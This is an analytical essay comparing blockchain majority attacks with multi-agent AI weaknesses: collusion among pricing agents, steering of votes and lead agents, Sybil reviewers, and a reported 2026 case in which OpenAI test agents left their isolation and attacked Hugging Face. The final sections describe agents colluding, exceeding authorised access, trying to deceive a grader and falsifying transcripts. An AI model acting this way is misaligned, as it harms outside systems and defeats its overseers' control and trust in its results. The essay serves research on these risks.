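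Agents that set prices directly behave similarly, but the behaviour is fragile. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two agents that valued future profits kept prices 22% above the Nash level. Three such agents kept prices 36% above it, but five kept them only 3% above. When one of two agents valued only immediate profit, prices were about 10% above the Nash level. Pairing a language model with a simpler learning program kept prices near the competitive level, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found no such effect from mixing language models made by different companies.

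Agents can collude more steadily when they are pushed to earn more. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents kept prices more stable and divided profits more evenly after an automatic method had rewritten their prompts to increase profit. In a simulated market where households trade electricity, *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) found that sellers gradually raised prices above the Nash equilibrium level, exploiting the fact that buyers could save little by going elsewhere.

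### How much of this resembles selfish mining?

The free-sharing game is the least like selfish mining, because an agent gains nothing by keeping a sales figure to itself, while a selfish miner gains by hiding blocks. The payoffs therefore cannot explain why o3 withheld information, and a model of rational miners would not help predict it.

Malenfant's game has a threshold, as mining does, and Sol and Nemotron-3 Ultra acted in line with it when they were maximising their own payoff. But an agent that declines to inspect gains by avoiding the cost of inspection and the lost reward. Its partner's failure is a side effect that adds nothing to this gain, so the behaviour is free-riding.

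The simulated markets are the closest to selfish mining, because firms profit from holding back by lowering the total amount produced. Fewer blocks in the chain make the puzzle easier, and less output raises the price. Unlike in selfish mining, the losers are the buyers, who pay the higher price, while a rival that keeps producing gains the most. A large enough miner can profit from withholding alone, but a firm that cuts its output alone earns less than before. Restricting output therefore works only as long as several firms do it, which makes it a form of collusion. None of these experiments let an agent time the release of hidden work to make a rival's work worthless, as a selfish miner does.

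## What does a majority of mining power buy, and what does it cost?

A minority that withholds blocks has to release them at the right moment, because its secret branch will usually fall behind at some point. A miner with more than half of the mining power can wait, because its branch eventually becomes the longest and the rest of the network then switches to it.

### What a majority can and cannot do

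The best-known use of a majority is double spending, in which the attacker pays a merchant or an exchange and later reverses the payment by publishing a longer branch. A minority can try this too, but only a majority is certain to succeed.

A majority can also collect all the rewards by orphaning every block that others find. Rosenfeld (2012) points out in *Analysis of hashrate-based double-spending* that the other miners would then quit for lack of income, which would make the majority easier to keep.

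A majority can also ignore blocks to keep transactions it chooses out of the chain. Kroll, Davey and Felten (2013), in *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining, or Bitcoin in the Presence of Adversaries*, add that other miners might help, because if the majority announces that it will orphan any block containing a certain user's payments, they have a reason to leave those payments out too.

A majority cannot spend other people's coins. Every payment needs a digital signature that only the owner of the coins can produce, and the computers that maintain the ledger check the signatures themselves. They reject an invalid block however much work went into it. For the same reason, as Nakamoto noted, an attacker cannot create coins out of nothing. A majority can only choose among histories that pass these checks. A vote among AI agents may have no such separate check on the winning answer.

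Even among valid histories, the longest chain prevails only if people accept it. In March 2013, a software fault split Bitcoin into two branches. Kroll and colleagues describe how the miners agreed to abandon the longer branch, giving up the rewards they had earned on it.

### The chance of catching up

Nakamoto calculated the chance that an attacker who has fallen behind ever draws level. Let q be the attacker's share of the mining power and p everyone else's, so that p + q = 1. Write r for the chance of ever gaining one block on the honest chain. With probability q, the attacker finds the next block and has gained it at once. With probability p, honest miners find the next block, and the attacker then has to gain two, which has probability r². So r = q + pr², and if q is smaller than p, the solution is r = q/p. An attacker who is z blocks behind has to do this z times, so the chance of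 catching up is

(q/p)^z

An attacker six blocks behind has about a 0.6% chance of ever catching up if it controls 30% of the mining power, and about a 30% chance if it controls 45%. An attacker with half or more always catches up eventually.

These figures understate the risk to a merchant who waits for six blocks before handing over the goods. The attacker starts mining in secret when it makes the payment, so by the time the honest miners have found six blocks, an attacker with 30% of the power has found between two and three on average. The fuller formula therefore takes each number of blocks the attacker might have found, multiplies its probability by the chance of catching up from there, and adds up the results.

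Nakamoto simplified this calculation by assuming that the honest blocks take exactly the average time. They sometimes take longer, which gives the attacker more time. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2017), in *Double Spend Races*, corrected for this, as Rosenfeld had done earlier. Against an attacker with 30% of the power, a merchant who waits for ten blocks runs a 6.5% risk, compared with 4.2% by Nakamoto's formula. To keep the risk below 0.1%, the merchant has to wait for 32 blocks instead of 24.

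The table compares the simple formula with the corrected one.

| Attacker's share (q) | Chance of catching up from six behind | Chance of reversing a payment after six blocks | Blocks to wait for a risk below 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.0002% | 0.06% | 6 |
| 20% | 0.02% | 2.3% | 13 |
| 30% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 32 |
| 40% | 8.8% | 49.3% | 133 |
| 45% | 30% | 73.4% | 539 |
| 50% or more | 100% | 100% | No number is enough |

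The risk thus rises steeply well before the attacker has a majority. Bitcoin users commonly wait for six blocks, but Rosenfeld notes that this number arbitrarily assumes that no attacker has more than 10% of the power and that a 0.1% risk is acceptable. A merchant can judge the risk somewhat better by also checking how long the blocks took. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco show that the same number of blocks gives less protection if they arrived slowly.

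### What an attack costs

An attacker with a majority of the mining power is certain to succeed eventually, but it can take a long time. In *Trust at Scale*, Budish (2024) calculates how long an attack lasts if the attacker makes its payments over six blocks and the recipients wait for another six. The attack takes at least as long as the honest miners need to find 12 blocks, which is normally two hours. With 51.2% of the power, it takes nine and a half hours on average, because the attacker gains on the honest chain slowly. With 60%, it takes a little over two hours. The cheapest attack uses about 59% of the power and costs as much as the honest miners spend on 20 blocks. Budish suggests that the name "51% attack" may have made people overestimate the cost.

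Budish combines this cost with what miners earn. Anyone can start mining, so people join until miners together spend about as much on machines and electricity as they receive in rewards. If each block pays $250,000, roughly the average for Bitcoin in recent years, miners spend about $250,000 per block. An outside attacker has to outspend them, but only while the attack lasts. In the example, that costs about 20 × $250,000, or $5 million. An attack that brings in more than this is profitable, so to deter attacks, the payment per block has to be at least 5% of what an attacker could gain.

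An attacker pays only once, but the network has to pay miners for every block because an attack could come at any time. To deter an attack worth $1 billion, the network would have to pay miners $50 million per block, or about $2.6 trillion a year. This cost grows in proportion to what an attacker could gain. Police and courts are much cheaper to scale up because the threat of prison protects many banks at once.

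Longer waits reduce how much the network must pay to deter an attack. If the payments and the wait together take a week, the network has to pay, per block, only 0.09% of the possible gain. Even so, deterring an attack worth $10 billion would cost about $478 billion a year.

Nobody knows how much an attacker could gain, so these figures are hypothetical. Budish concludes that if people came to rely on proof of work for very large payments, they would have to pay miners enormous amounts or accept the risk of attack. Bitcoin's early use for small payments is consistent with this, since there was little to steal.

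The attack may cost much less than $5 million, because the attacker also earns the rewards for the blocks on its own branch. Budish proves that these rewards cover the whole cost if the attacker is as efficient as the honest miners, the puzzle gets no harder during the attack, and the coin keeps its price. Budish calls it unrealistic to assume no extra costs, but the result shows that an attack may cost little when the attacker can expect the price to hold.

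### The difference between renting and owning

All of these figures count only the cost of using the machines for a few hours, so they apply to an attacker who can rent machines or put them to other work afterwards. Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Spend Counterattacks*, accept that rented power and block rewards can make an attack cheap, and propose that the victim fight back in the same way, by gathering a majority of its own and extending the original branch until it is the longest again. The two sides would then be in a war of attrition, in which each pays to continue and hopes that the other gives up. Budish considers the argument valid, but objects that every large recipient of coins would have to be able and willing to launch a majority attack at a moment's notice.

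An attacker who has to buy machines risks much more, because Bitcoin's specialised chips would lose their value along with the coins if an attack destroyed confidence in the currency. Nakamoto argued that a majority miner would do better to follow the rules than to undermine its own wealth, and this applies to the machines as well.

Budish estimates the size of this effect. At $250,000 per block, Bitcoin's mining machines are worth about $12.5 billion, and an outsider would have to buy as many again to match them. If an attack made those machines worthless, it would cost about 2,500 times the $5 million needed to use them for a few hours. The payments needed to deter an attack worth $100 billion would then fall from about two and a half times the world's annual economic output to just over $100 billion a year.

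Mining machines can become worthless even if the coin does not. Budish assumes that 40% of a miner's costs are for machines and the rest for running them. If the price of the coin fell permanently by 40%, the miner's income would only just cover the running costs, leaving nothing to pay for the machines.

This is probably a large part of why nobody had carried out a majority attack on Bitcoin by the time Budish wrote. But it is an uncomfortable source of security, because it works only if an attack would also ruin everyone else who holds the coin. It also doesn't deter an attacker who wants that to happen.

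### Attacks that aim at collapse

Kroll and colleagues doubted that anyone would use a majority to steal. Once people feared that their payments might be reversed, they would stop accepting the coin, and the attacker could not steal enough to recover its costs. But an attacker might want people to lose confidence in the coin. Kroll and colleagues called this a Goldfinger attack, after the James Bond villain who plans to make the gold in Fort Knox radioactive so that his own gold will be worth more.

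They gave three possible motives. A government might want to stop illegal trade, a protest movement might object to the currency, or an investor might have shorted it, betting that its price would fall. In 2013 they thought governments were the most plausible attackers, because protesters would lack the resources and it did not seem possible for an investor to place a large enough bet.

They modelled the cost of protection as a game between an attacker and the holders of the currency. The holders first decide how much to pay miners, and the attacker then decides whether to outspend them. If destroying the currency is worth $30 million to the attacker, the holders have to pay at least $30 million to prevent it, and they will do so only if their coins are worth more than that. Budish's condition also ties the payment to miners to the attacker's gain, but here the gain does not depend on what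 anyone could steal on the chain.

Uncertainty about the attacker's gain makes the holders' position worse. Suppose their coins are worth $100 million and the attacker's gain is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $200 million. The holders do best to pay $50 million, which saves the currency only a quarter of the time. Paying more would make the coins safer but leave the holders with less of the coins' value.

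A credible threat alone might be enough. If people sell because they expect an attack, the price falls, mining pays less, and some miners leave. An attack then becomes cheaper, which gives the remaining holders more reason to sell. However, Qubic's doubtful claim to a majority of Monero's mining power did not set off such a spiral.

Betting on a collapse in Bitcoin's price has become easier since 2013. Budish reports that in April 2024, investors held Bitcoin futures (contracts to trade at a set price on a later date) worth about $9 billion on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and about $24 billion on the major cryptocurrency exchanges. An attacker who lost $12.5 billion worth of machines, and whose attack halved the price, would need a short position of about $25 billion to break even. That would have been most of the market, and hard to build up unnoticed. A short seller would therefore have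 struggled to recover the cost of an attack that required buying the machines. This limit does not apply to governments, which need no profit, or to attackers who can avoid buying the machines.

### Attacks on smaller coins

Majority attacks have succeeded on smaller currencies. Budish lists eight between 2018 and 2021 on currencies that had split off from Bitcoin or Ethereum. The table shows the six on Bitcoin Gold and Ethereum Classic, with the sums the press reported as stolen.

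| Currency | Date | Amount stolen | Most blocks replaced | Value of all coins the day before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bitcoin Gold | May 2018 | $18.6 million | 22 (about 4 hours) | $1.0 billion |
| Ethereum Classic | January 2019 | $1.1 million | 140 (30 minutes) | $560 million |
| Bitcoin Gold | January 2020 | $72,000 | 16 (about 3 hours) | $190 million |
| Ethereum Classic | 1 August 2020 | $5.6 million | 3,700 (13 hours) | $860 million |
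| Ethereum Classic | 6 August 2020 | $1.7 million | 4,200 (15 hours) | $840 million |
| Ethereum Classic | 29 August 2020 | Unknown | 7,000 (25 hours) | $760 million |

The 2018 theft from Bitcoin Gold equalled about three-quarters of an average day's transactions. The attackers of Ethereum Classic in August 2020 replaced thousands of blocks, so waiting for a few dozen would not have protected against them.

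The attacks on Ethereum Classic also bear on the argument that an attacker destroys its own wealth. The total value of the coins fell by only about 2% between the eve of the first August attack and the eve of the second, and by about 12% over the whole month. Prices depend on many other things, so the attacks may have done more harm than these figures suggest. But an attacker who still held the coins would have kept most of their value. That three attacks came within a month also fits Budish's point that, under proof of work, surviving or suffering one attack does not make the next more expensive.

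The press speculated that the attackers partly wanted to damage the coins, but Budish notes that the reports contain few details. The known thefts are therefore good evidence that majority attacks can be profitable, but weaker evidence that people carry out Goldfinger attacks, which are meant to damage the coin itself.

When Budish first warned in 2018 that larger currencies might be exposed too, many people replied that users would not accept the result of an attack. They could agree to abandon the attacker's branch, as Bitcoin's miners had abandoned the longer branch in 2013, or they could go to court. Budish agrees that such responses could make attacks harder, but points out that they rely on the trusted people and institutions that Bitcoin was meant to do without. Users could also change the puzzle so that the attacker's specialised chips stopped working. But honest miners' chips would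 stop working too, and everyone would have to mine with general-purpose machines, which the next attacker could rent at little risk.

### Taking power instead of buying it

Budish's condition assumes that the attacker pays for its computing power. In November 2026, the mining company Braiins reported that attackers had been diverting the work of other people's Bitcoin machines and collecting the rewards. According to *Hackers Have Been Remotely Hijacking Bitcoin Miners’ Computing Power* (Torpey, 2026), the machines kept running at full power and appeared to be working normally, so their owners kept paying for the electricity.

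Braiins recorded 19 episodes in Latin America between 7 and 12 November, each affecting 120 to 400 mining sites. On 20 November it recorded four more, mostly in Europe, each affecting 1,050 to 1,600 sites for between 6 and 49 minutes. The peak amount of power diverted grew about elevenfold in two weeks. Braiins suspects that the attackers were testing their methods, but has not confirmed that the same people were behind both waves.

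In a separate incident that month, attackers redirected machines belonging to just over a dozen clients of Luxor, a mining services company. Researchers had documented a similar diversion in 2014 that brought in an estimated $83,000.

The 2026 diversions came nowhere near a majority of mining power. EconoTimes' *Braiins Says BGP Campaign Affected More Than 1,000 Mining Sites* (2026) puts their peak at about one in 550 of all attempts to solve Bitcoin's puzzle. To reach half and stay there for hours, the attackers would have had to divert about 275 times as much power. They used the power they diverted to collect ordinary mining rewards, which CoinDesk estimated at less than $17,000 in total. A diversion large enough to rewrite the chain would have cost so many miners their income that they would probably have noticed quickly.

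The diversions still expose a gap in the economic argument. An attacker who brings in new machines has to match the whole network, but one who takes over existing machines needs only half of them, because each machine the attacker gains is one the honest miners lose. The attacker also does not pay for the electricity, and if the price of the coin collapses, the owners bear the loss in the machines' value. High payments to miners and expensive specialised chips therefore do little to deter an attacker who can take control of other people's machines.

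## Can a majority of AI agents capture a joint decision?

A majority of miners cannot make the network accept an invalid block, but a group of AI agents often has no such check on its decisions. The number of agents needed to get a wrong answer accepted depends on the aggregator, which combines the agents' answers.

In a majority vote, each agent answers separately and the most common answer wins, even with less than half of the votes. If two of five agents give the same wrong answer and the other three each give a different one, the wrong answer shared by the two wins. In a debate, the agents read one another's answers and revise their own, usually before a vote. A group can also have a lead agent that takes input from the others and decides alone, like the arbiter in Anthropic's search for security flaws.

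### One half or one third?

Suppose five agents split three to two between answers A and B. A rule that uses only these answers, and treats all agents and all answers alike, cannot determine which side is right. If it favours the larger side, it picks the right answer when two agents are faulty and the wrong one when three are. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves that if a rule of this kind picks the right answer more than half the time against any faulty minority, it must fail more than half the time against the smallest faulty majority.

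A stricter limit applies to a different problem, reaching agreement among parties who can only send each other messages. In 1980, Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved that such parties are sure to agree only if fewer than a third of them are faulty. Three parties therefore can't guarantee agreement if even one of them lies. Suppose A tells B "yes" and tells C "no". B will hear from C that A said "no", and can't tell whether A gave two different answers or C is lying about what A said.

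This limit assumes that messages arrive on time and that everyone knows who the participants are and who sent each message. It also assumes that a faulty party can tell different parties different things, and that nobody can prove what someone else said. If the parties sign their messages, C can show B the "no" that A signed, and the one-third limit no longer applies. The guarantee is only that the honest parties will settle on the same answer, which may be wrong.

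When a trusted counter collects the votes, as when a company collects its own agents' answers, each agent sends one answer to one recipient. An agent therefore cannot give different answers to different recipients, and the threshold for capturing the decision is one half. The one-third limit applies to agents that have different owners and no counter they all trust. Its resemblance to the one-third threshold for selfish mining is a coincidence.

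Both limits apply to procedures that honest participants follow exactly, but language models often fail to do so. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group a number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of them. In each round, each agent proposed a number, gave a reason and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or failed after 50 rounds. No agent had any stake in which number won.

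Even with no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for the model Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. The rate of valid agreement fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Mentioning in the prompt that malicious agents might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four faulty agents to a group of eight honest ones. The faulty agents could not tell different agents different things, which made the problem easier than the classical one, where known algorithms guarantee agreement with up to three faulty agents in such a group. Yet even one faulty agent made valid agreement much rarer, mostly because the groups ran out of time. The groups seldom settled on an invalid number, but this is weak evidence that a minority cannot steer a group, because the faulty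 agents were trying to prevent agreement and had no number of their own to promote. The experiment shows that one agent in nine can block a decision, whereas a miner with a ninth of the mining power cannot stop a blockchain from growing.

### When most agents give the wrong answer

*The Consensus Trap* tested votes among five agents, some of which the researchers had steered towards the same wrong answer. The table shows how often the vote was right on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems.

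| Model | 1 agent steered | 2 steered | 3 steered | 4 steered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.5% | 96.0% | 19.4% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 96.9% | 96.9% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 98.4% | 98.4% | 80.5% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.4% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 85.2% |

For the first three models, accuracy collapses as soon as the steered agents are a majority. Qwen3 30B mostly keeps its accuracy, so many of its steered agents must still have given the right answer. An attacker can therefore control fewer votes than the number of agents it has reached.

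Debate helped little. When the agents read one another's full answers and revised their own before voting, accuracy rose by an average of 4.0 percentage points if most agents were steered, and fell by 5.2 points if only one or two were. The agents did much better when they took turns extending a single unfinished answer, so that an honest agent could insert a correction before the others had committed themselves. With most agents steered, a vote over several answers written this way was 25.1 points more accurate than an ordinary vote.

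This does not contradict the one-half barrier, which applies only to rules that use the final answers alone. But in all the tasks, an agent could check an answer by working through the problem. A correct minority would probably have more difficulty on a question of judgement, where a correction is harder to recognise.

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had a lead agent read five peers' answers and short justifications before making the final decision. They varied how many of the peers argued for the same wrong answer. The table shows how often two lead agents were right on questions about race and ethnicity from BBQ, a test of social bias. One version of these questions leaves out the information needed to answer, so the correct reply is "unknown", while the other clearly identifies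 the right person.

| Peers giving the wrong answer | GPT-4o, answer not in text | o4-mini, answer not in text | GPT-4o, answer in text | o4-mini, answer in text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 99% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| 3 | 88% | 67% | 79% | 88% |
| 4 | 47% | 55% | 60% | 83% |
| 5 | 24% | 28% | 52% | 72% |

A majority has less control over a lead agent than over a vote. Three wrong peers out of five would win every vote, but GPT-4o, as the lead agent, still answered correctly most of the time. But on questions that the text did not answer, its accuracy fell from 98% with no peers to 24% when all five peers were wrong. Similarly, on difficult science and maths questions, its accuracy fell from 54% with no wrong peers to 41% with three and 20% with five.

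Part of this drop may have occurred because the lead agent was following instructions. The prompts told it to combine all the agents' views into one conclusion and to choose its answer "based on the responses generated by other agents". A lead agent told to solve the problem first and then consult its peers might be harder to sway. The models tested are also old, though o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, was still vulnerable.

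Wrong peers lowered accuracy more when they ran on a larger model. With Qwen2.5 7B as the lead agent and three wrong peers running on the same model, accuracy on a set of exam questions was 29.9%. It was 22.6% when the wrong peers ran on Qwen2.5 14B. In one case described by Ko and colleagues, the lead agent sided with a single wrong peer running on the larger model against four correct ones.

### One agent that never gives way

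Repeated discussion gives a persistent minority more influence. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe it with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to explain how people's opinions change in groups. After each round of discussion, an agent's new opinion is

γ × initial opinion + (1−γ) × [α × current opinion + (1−α) × average of the others' opinions]

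Here γ is the agent's attachment to its initial opinion, and α is its resistance to changing its current one. This γ is unrelated to the γ that denotes the tie-breaking share in mining. The average can give some agents more weight than others.

If the other agents have no attachment to their initial opinions, a single agent that never changes its mind eventually brings everyone it can reach, directly or through others, to its view. The size of the group affects only how long this takes. Honest miners, by contrast, ignore a small miner that insists on its own shorter branch.

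If the others stay partly attached to their initial opinions, the stubborn agent determines only part of the outcome, and how much depends on its position in the network. Suppose each of the other agents eventually gives equal weight to its own initial opinion and to what it hears, and listens equally to everyone it is connected to. The formulas in Abedini and colleagues then give the stubborn agent the following shares of the group's average final opinion.

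| Position of the stubborn agent | 6 agents | 60 agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the centre, with all messages passing through it | 58% | 51% |
| In a group where everyone talks to everyone | 31% | 3% |
| At the edge, connected only to the centre | 23% | 2% |

Adding honest agents thus protects a group against a stubborn member but does little against a stubborn coordinator, because an attacker who controls the coordinator does not need a majority.

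Abedini and colleagues report that, in their experiments, the model closely matched how groups of language-model agents changed their opinions. The model is compatible with the lead-agent results, where one wrong peer made almost no difference, because those lead agents heard their peers once and then decided, while the model describes agents that keep influencing one another over many rounds.

### What happens as the group grows

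A group can also move towards an outcome that no one is promoting. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, such as "her" or "his". They gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters, and nobody asks the group as a whole to agree.

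All the agents in a group ran on the same model. To study large groups with less computation, the researchers recorded how likely the model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then simulated agents with those probabilities. The simulations closely matched direct runs with the models.

The groups nearly always settled on one word, but not always the one that individual agents preferred at first. Interaction sometimes strengthened an existing preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created one where the agents had started out neutral. Groups running on Qwen QwQ-32B or Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups running on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 settled on "his", although individual agents of all four models started with nearly identical preferences.

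Larger groups made more predictable choices. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. This size ranged from two agents for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". With "straight" and "gay", single Llama agents preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay".

These results come from a simple game with two equally good answers, so they measure bias rather than error. They still give reason not to treat a large group's agreement as evidence that it weighed the options well, since a thousand agents running on one model may reach an outcome that the model's biases had already determined. The task also matters a great deal. Agents in the number game agreed less often as the group grew, but they had a range of numbers to choose from and only 50 rounds.

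### Why headcount is a poor measure of power

The case for asking several agents rests on the Condorcet jury theorem. If each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Suppose five independent agents answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 30% of the time. The chance that exactly three are wrong is 13.2%, exactly four 2.8%, and all five 0.2%, so the majority is wrong about 16% of the time.

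Now suppose that three of the five agents are copies of one model and always give the same answer. They decide every vote, so the majority is wrong 30% of the time, as if the group had one member. Anyone who can mislead the copied model controls the decision.

Real agents fall between these extremes. Statisticians estimate how many independent votes a group of N is worth with the formula N / (1 + (N−1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors, from 0 if their errors are unrelated to 1 if they always err together. Repeated attempts by one model often share mistakes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates that with a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent votes.

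Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

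The correct answer in this test was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and the researchers deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. However, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result on a legal benchmark, where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4%.

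The average correlation between models' errors can also hide cases where every model fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on a set of competition maths problems and found that all of them failed on the same 5.2%, so no vote could have found the right answer to those problems. An estimate based on how often pairs of models failed together had predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems.

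Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a whole group may make a larger share of those mistakes together.

The number of agents has no fixed relation to their influence, unlike a miner's share of the computing power. Nine agents may contribute only as much information as two, even though the vote counts all nine.

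### The price of another vote

Unlike the cost of a majority of mining power, the cost of adding another instance of a model is only the cost of running it, and doesn't depend on what is at stake in the decision. For example, Chen's test of all 67 models on maths and science questions cost about $111.

Cheap instances also make it easy to create Sybil identities, which are invented participants. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces the idea to a 2002 paper by Douceur and warns that such identities could undermine any process that relies on the number of agents. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes rules for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, says each additional identity costs almost nothing.

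This is already happening in a public registry of AI agents. ERC-8004, which started in January 2026, lets anyone register agents on a blockchain and rate other people's. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed its records on three blockchains up to 13 May. By then the registry had more than 170,000 agents, but no more than 15% on each chain had both a valid registration file and a working service.

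The researchers flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum as coordinated Sybil identities, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. On Base, removing the flagged reviews left 86.8% of the rated agents with no valid reviews. The median cost of manipulating a reputation was 5.5 US cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains.

Xiong and colleagues provide evidence that votes are easy to obtain, but not that those votes can capture a decision, because the ratings are only one input to it. Sybil identities are also mainly a problem for open systems. A company that runs its own team of agents decides how many can vote, so an outsider cannot simply add more. Such a team is more exposed to errors that its agents share, or to someone taking control of agents that already have a vote.

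### Are language models more sceptical than other programs?

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, argue that language-model agents resist bad messages better than traditional agents do. The traditional agents in their tests were simple programs with preset answers. They connected seven agents in different network patterns. Groups of traditional agents failed once more than two or three members were malicious, while groups of language models often reached the right answer even when six of the seven were. On maths problems, a group in which every agent could communicate with every other answered nine out of ten questions correctly.

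The maths result is weaker than it looks because the malicious agents seem to have been weaker models that made more mistakes, rather than agents determined to mislead. If all six had always been wrong, at most 14% of the initial answers could have been right, but 63% were.

A test of whether agents could handle safety-related questions appropriately is more convincing, because only 27% of the initial answers were right. After the agents in the fully connected group exchanged messages, 74% of the answers were right, so the agents with correct answers must have persuaded many of the others. When all messages instead passed through one central agent, 94% of the final answers were right if that agent was honest, but only 34% if it was malicious. This fits the prediction by Abedini and colleagues that an agent's position can matter more than the number of agents on its side.

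Zheng and colleagues used only ten questions per task and chose them to separate strong models from weak ones, so the exact percentages mean little. The classical one-third limit concerns what an algorithm can guarantee against the worst possible behaviour. A good score against error-prone models is no such guarantee, so it does not support their description of their groups as exceeding the limit. They then designed a system that gives confident agents more weight, but *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) objects that one version relies on faulty agents to report their confidence honestly.

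Resistance to being steered seems to depend on the model and on whether it can check the answer. Qwen3 30B mostly resisted on maths problems, while Llama 3.3 did not. When all five peers disagreed with it, o4-mini was right 72% of the time if the text contained the answer, but only 28% of the time if the correct answer was that nobody could know.

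## How do AI agents come to act together and take over shared resources?

Miners join a pool for steadier income or, if the pool withholds blocks successfully, possibly higher income. AI agents rarely have an agreement to divide the proceeds. They may still cooperate because each expects to gain, but they may also copy one another, or make the same choice independently because they share a model and its training. Changing the rewards should affect agents that act for gain, but not necessarily agents that copy one another.

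### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It gave each agent its own task and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report says the agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. It calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation.

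OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

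Many of these agents were stuck. Each had to exploit one particular flaw, which in some tasks could not give the agent what it needed. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work longer were more likely to join the board.

The agents were trying to get a passing score on tasks they could not solve. Within hours, they found a way to produce the expected answer to any task. But they had read a paper describing the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the answer. Much of their later work, including the attack, was an attempt to learn about this grader and deceive it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers. Analyzing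 the actual rewards would therefore not explain the attack, which makes sense only given what the agents believed about those rewards.

OpenAI's report describes the agents as trying to steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were looking more for information about the grader. Wijk's team had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every motive that appeared in their reasoning.

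| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or returning a favour | 21 |

Either way, most of the agents expected the attack to help them pass. The counts are less certain, because the investigators did not have time to check the tags carefully. They analyzed the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though the only falsifications the investigators found were small tests.

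### Helping without being paid

Expected gain explains less of what happened on the message board before the attack. Agents usually shared discoveries without any clear benefit to their own task, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding. o3, an earlier OpenAI model, behaved in the opposite way in the game where sharing was free.

Some agents risked their own tasks to run experiments for the group. For example, an agent might shut down the program it was supposed to attack to let the others see whether a modified version would replace it. If the replacement failed, the agent had almost no chance of completing its task. Others recruited volunteers, often choosing agents that had nearly used up their computing budget. When one volunteer hesitated, another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the volunteer's score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds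 of others.

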